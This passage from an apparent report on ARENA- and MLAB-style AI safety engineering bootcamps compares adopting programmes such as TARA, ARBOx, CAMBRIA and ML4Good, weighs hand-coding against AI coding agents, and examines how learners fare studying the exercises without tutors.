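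Judging what participants produce would give better evidence than surveys. In 2023, McDougall and O'Rourke wanted to assess projects on criteria including depth of understanding, originality and code quality. ARENA's report on the eighth edition still relies mostly on surveys. That edition did give participants a little more time for research by adding a hackathon, and they valued the second chance to run a small project of their own.

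### Writing code by hand when AI can write it

ARENA used to advise against using AI assistants, on the grounds that people understand a transformer better when they work out details such as its exact matrix multiplications. McDougall has since relaxed this advice, but writes in *New ARENA material* that some of the reasoning still holds.

He also gives reasons to use ARENA's material instead of giving a research paper to a coding agent. Someone has already checked that the notebooks run, so learners don't lose time to broken imports and old library versions. The explanations connect each method to the rest of the field, and the tests show what each function should do. Used this way, the exercises are more like a guided tour of a research result than the rapid drills that Shlegeris recommended.

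sturb goes further and argues that agents can now take care of many of the details that fill the notebooks. The hardest parts of research are asking good questions and designing experiments that answer them. ARENA mainly teaches the coding, which is the part that AI can most easily take over. Agents can already do far more than fill in a function. Raffel (2026), in *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, describes giving one a few papers and a generic outline of the research process. After a few hours on a machine with graphics processors, it could produce a plausible workshop paper.

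Some programming teachers still want students to write code themselves. One course's instructions, *System Configuration*, require students to switch off all AI code completion and generation while they work on assignments. The data science course book *Using LLMs Well* argues that professionals must understand programming to supervise code written by AI, and that they gain this understanding by doing the early exercises themselves.

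That argument depends on AI being worse at professional work than at beginners' exercises, and Raffel's experience suggests the gap has narrowed a great deal. Researchers still have to decide whether an experiment shows what it seems to show, and knowing what the code does helps them decide. But people may not need to write every function to learn this. sturb thinks they can also pick it up by doing research and discussing it with others.

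*Using LLMs Well* recommends AI for laborious work that people could do themselves and can easily check. A reader of the 2025 guide applied much the same rule to ARENA. An AI assistant can add the code that logs a model's results, and the learner can look it over and use the time saved for the important parts. The rule is harder to apply to ARENA's short functions with supplied tests, because the features that make them good practice also make them very easy to check and so easy to hand over to an AI.

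There is little sign so far that AI has made ARENA's material quicker to learn alone. The estimated time to learn the interpretability week's material alone fell from 3.5 weeks in the sixth edition to 2.4 in the eighth, but ARENA changed that week's content in between. The estimates for neural-network basics and reinforcement learning stayed about the same.

Participants in ARENA's eighth edition seem to want both agentic coding, in which AI agents do much of the programming, and coding from scratch. Agentic coding was among the topics they most often asked ARENA to add, and one participant said the day spent building GPT-2 from scratch felt like months of learning in a few hours.

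## Which other programmes adopted the format, and does it work without teaching staff?

Most programmes that adopted the format reused the exercises from MLAB or ARENA, usually in a shorter course. ML4Good also wrote some notebooks of its own, and a bootcamp at Aalto University in Finland copied MLAB's intensity but not its exercises. Almost all of these programmes had teachers. No completion rates are available for people who work through the exercises without a teacher.

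### Programmes that reused the exercises

The first copies of MLAB appeared a year after the original. Barnard, Hardie and colleagues organised a camp in Cambridge, England, in January 2023 for people with little or no experience of machine learning. Participants directed their own work through the first two weeks of MLAB, with mentors nearby. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a group in Massachusetts, planned a similar winter bootcamp, and *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)* (hannah, 2023) mentions camps in Boston and Berkeley early that year.

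CaMLAB, Cambridge's second round, had a timetable of ten working days. Participants would build a ray tracer, a ResNet, a backpropagation framework and a GPT model, then spend two days each on interpretability and reinforcement learning. The organisers left out BERT and training across several processors, which were both in the original MLAB. Rio P planned almost the same ten days for a small MLAB in Oxford and noted that the winter bootcamp had condensed the curriculum in a similar way.

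Later programmes switched to ARENA's exercises. In January 2025, the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) started ARBOx, a two-week course. OAISI credited CaMLAB with inspiring the syllabus, but the course is a condensed version of ARENA. CBAI also condensed ARENA for CAMBRIA, a three-week course in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *CAMBRIA's 1st edition*, a participant wrote that they liked the content but found it easy to lose sight of the big picture among the implementation details. They wanted parts of the notebooks cut, because the organisers had compressed the course without adapting them.

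TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, began in Sydney and Melbourne in 2025 for people who could not leave a job or family for several weeks. According to TARA's *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline*, participants met on 14 Saturdays, covered about one day of ARENA material each week, and spent the last three weeks on projects. ARENA's full curriculum would have taken 25 weeks at that pace, so TARA left out reinforcement learning.

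In the summer of 2025, participants in the Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp studied ARENA's material remotely for five weeks, then met in Finland for a week of research. About half were part-time, and an organiser helped each part-time participant choose a subset of the exercises.

### ML4Good's notebooks

ML4Good (ML for Good) names both MLAB and ARENA as inspirations in its code repository. It describes them as mainly about engineering, and its own programme includes many more workshops on strategy, governance and AI safety concepts.

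Some of its notebooks cover the same topics as ARENA, such as optimisers and transformers. Others cover different topics, such as Grad-CAM, a method for finding which parts of an image influenced a classifier. The two main reinforcement-learning workbooks each come in an "empty" version, a harder empty version and a "complete" version, which resemble ARENA's stubs and reference solutions. The repository's list of notebooks mentions no unit tests, although individual notebooks may contain them.

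ML4Good has also borrowed exercises directly. At a ten-day camp in Britain in March 2024, most of the notebooks were simplified versions of ARENA's. A typical day ran from nine in the morning to nine at night, and participants spent perhaps an hour and a half of it on notebooks. Lectures, discussions and group projects filled most of the rest. Two participants who wrote about the camp praised the teachers and the other participants, and both said the sessions had made them take AI governance more seriously as something technical people could work on. One already knew much of the technical material, and the teachers encouraged that person to spend the notebook sessions on related work, such as criticising papers.

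By 2026, ML4Good had shortened its camps to eight days and split them into a technical track and a governance and strategy track (ML4Good, 2026).

### A bootcamp without set exercises

The Aalto bootcamp's organiser wanted to attend MLAB but could not for visa reasons, so decided to recreate the setting in Finland. The organiser describes the result in *ML Summer Bootcamp Reflection*. The course took place in August 2022 and required about seven hours of work a day for nine days. Sixteen people applied and the organiser accepted nine, of whom eight came and five finished.

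Participants could depart from the curriculum and set their own goals. In the first few days most of them studied similar topics, and they had long discussions about backpropagation and what goes on inside a neural network. Several people thought these discussions were the best part of the course. Even the more experienced participants found gaps in their understanding. One day included nearly four hours on AI risk with an independent researcher.

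By the fifth day, participants were working on noticeably different things. One said it had become much like learning alone, another felt there had been too much freedom, and a third found some of the conversations too advanced. Participants suggested pair programming on each of the first two days, but the organiser did not know how to run it and never tried.

A shared sequence of exercises would have helped with this, because people can only pair up easily if they are working on the same thing, but it might not have been enough. The Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp used ARENA's exercises and offered to match participants with partners, yet participants worked together only a few times. In *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp*, the organisers blame time zones, a lack of early social activities, and people working through the material at different speeds. In a classroom,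 the timetable keeps everyone on the same exercise.

| Programme | Exercises | Teaching support | Latest known edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge camps, including CaMLAB | MLAB | Mentors or TAs in the room | Spring 2023 |
| Oxford MLAB | MLAB | Two or three TAs for about ten people | Probably autumn 2023 |
| Aalto bootcamp | Participants' choice | Mostly each other | August 2022 |
| Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp | ARENA | One organiser online for 3–4 hours a day | Summer 2025 |
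| ARBOx | ARENA | Lectures and TAs | Summer 2026 |
| CAMBRIA | ARENA | TAs in the room | Summer 2026 |
| TARA | ARENA | One remote TA for 21 people in 2025 | Second round of 2026 |
| ML4Good | Its own and simplified ARENA | Teachers living on site | Autumn 2026 |

The 2026 entries come from announcements. OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx4* (2026) gives dates for a fourth ARBOx, and the events calendar *Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker* lists CAMBRIA cohorts in New York and Massachusetts. TARA has grown the most. *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes* reports that TARA accepted about 75 participants in six Asia-Pacific cities for its first round of the year.

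### Access to the material

MLAB's exercises were initially hard to obtain. A reader commenting on *Apply to the second iteration*, the call for applications to the August 2022 course, asked whether people could study the material without attending, then added that it was not public. Redwood Research has since let people request access to the curriculum.

The early offshoots therefore relied on people who already knew the course. Rudolf Laine, a TA at the first Cambridge camp, had learned the content at the original MLAB. When hannah recruited TAs for the next round, she especially wanted people who had completed MLAB, the winter bootcamp or the first Cambridge camp.

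ARENA publishes its exercises and solutions publicly on GitHub. Kaieda (2026), in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, counted 777 forks, which are copies made by other users, on 12 August 2026. The published material let the Finnish organisers start a course quickly without writing a curriculum. They decided to go ahead on 13 May 2025 and began teaching on 16 June. They also had help from ARENA's staff and used its computing setup, and one of them had attended ARENA.

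Public exercises are not necessarily free to republish. Kaieda found no licence file in ARENA's repository and advises learners not to post its code or answers. TARA asked ARENA for permission to use the curriculum. The study course ARENA in 12 Weeks sends learners to ARENA's own notebooks, so an exercise can change while a group is partway through the course. Its hosts suggest that each group note which version it started with.

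### Courses that chose other methods

ML Safety Scholars was a nine-week remote programme in 2022. Two of its three parts used public material, including labs and homework from an MIT machine-learning course, according to *ML Safety Scholars Curriculum*. The organisers assumed that access to such material was not the main problem, and they explain in *ML Safety Scholars* that they wanted to make it easier to learn from. They offered office hours, scheduled times for working together, and $4,500 for completing the programme.

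The Center for AI Safety built its *Introduction to ML Safety* from lectures, readings and assignments because university courses usually work that way, so universities would be more likely to teach it. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, uses discussions to teach concepts to large numbers of people. TARA reports that BlueDot plans to reach 100,000 people in four and a half years.

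### Studying without a tutor

Tests and reference solutions can replace part of a tutor's work, but a tutor can also explain why the code works, suggest what to skip and persuade a discouraged student to continue.

Kaieda studied ARENA alone and found the mathematics manageable, but mostly got stuck on tensor shapes because it was hard to picture how an operation rearranged the dimensions. The hints did not always explain why an implementation was correct, so Kaieda consulted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which also helped with experiments beyond the exercises. By August 2026, Kaieda had worked through one set on optimisation and the two main introductory sets on transformers, was partway through another on superposition, and had not started the last three chapters. Kaieda hopes to attend the course in London afterwards.

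Another learner, whose log is in *ARENA learning experience*, spent 42.7 hours on ARENA when it still had a chapter on training at scale. The second edition covered the same chapters in 24 taught days. *How to work through the ARENA program on your own* gives a figure, from memory, of six to seven hours of pair programming a day in a later edition. At that rate, 24 days would be 144 to 168 hours. The learner took less than a third of this, partly by skipping ray tracing, much of backpropagation and most of training at scale. Skipping is sensible for someone who already knows a topic or doesn't need it, but the log does not show how much the learner could do afterwards.

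A third person who studied ARENA alone was still confused by PPO after filling in the supplied code, and understood it only after writing the whole algorithm from an empty file. A good TA might have noticed the confusion, but one with a full classroom could have missed it.

The anonymous hosts of ARENA in 12 Weeks tried to manage without TAs by putting learners in fixed groups of two or three. Their *How the course works* sets out the rules of an early version. Learners read an explanation during the week, then met for three to four hours to work through a notebook on one shared screen, taking turns to type. When stuck, they were to read the solution and then re-derive the result in their own words, though only the group could check whether anyone had done so.

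Those meetings would total 36 to 48 hours over 12 weeks, about as many as the solitary learner logged. The hosts accepted that groups would leave notebooks unfinished, and they marked the most important sections. A later version, *ARENA in 12 weeks*, lets people start at any time and work at their own pace, and no longer mentions groups. It gives no figures for how many people have started or finished.

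TARA has the best completion figures of any programme with few staff. In 2025, 19 of its 21 participants finished with the help of one remote TA. TARA chose them from only 46 applicants and without interviews, so they were less heavily selected than ARENA's participants. On average, the 19 thought they would have had a 41.8% chance of completing ARENA's curriculum alone, and nine put it at 30% or lower.

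The two figures measure different things, since finishing TARA meant attending at least ten of the 14 sessions and completing a project, not working through all of ARENA. The estimates are also guesses by people who had just finished a course they liked. TARA gave participants several reasons to keep going besides the TA, including a lecture each Saturday, a new programming partner every week, and a deposit of 150 Australian dollars, returned with an extra 15 dollars if they finished. Its results are good evidence that a group can manage with little expert help, but they don't show that it could manage with none.

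The Finnish bootcamp is a harder test because its participants rarely worked together. The organisers had used an interview and a coding test to select them from about 80 applicants, and found them very independent. Participants also got significant help with the material from language models. Even so, several were very stressed, and the organiser who taught them spent part of his time reassuring people and cutting their workload to keep them from quitting. The organisers aimed to lose no more than a third of the participants, a dropout rate that people with experience of similar courses had called respectable.

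Good teachers still impressed people who could ask an AI instead. *CAMBRIA's 1st edition*, whose writer often prefers a language model to a TA, describes CAMBRIA's TAs as attentive and much better than TAs at top universities. CAMBRIA participants used almost no AI during the exercises. Richard Ren, who attended the first Cambridge camp, credited TAs and fellow participants with making his time at least three to five times as productive as studying alone. His estimate comes from the organisers' advertisement for the next camp.

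James Lester, who has worked on admissions and evaluation for ARBOx, thinks much of that course's value lies in the confidence, motivation and sense of direction it gives people, which he considers hard to get from studying ARENA alone. If he is right, better hints or an AI tutor would solve only part of the problem with self-study, because a learner who understands every exercise may still lack the motivation to continue.

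TARA has continued to use teachers as it grows. For its second round of 2026, TARA (2026) advertised for teachers to lead the Saturday sessions and help participants remotely, at 80 Australian dollars an hour for about 13 hours a week. Applicants needed to have completed most or all of ARENA.

People who want to study alone can find out with fairly little work whether it suits them. *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*, written by someone who attended in person, recommends doing enough of the preparatory exercises to move on, then the day on ResNets and the day on building a transformer, and recording how long each takes before committing to more. A reader calculated that the four taught weeks alone would take 20 weeks at one day's material a week, and warned that this would be a long time to put off starting a project.
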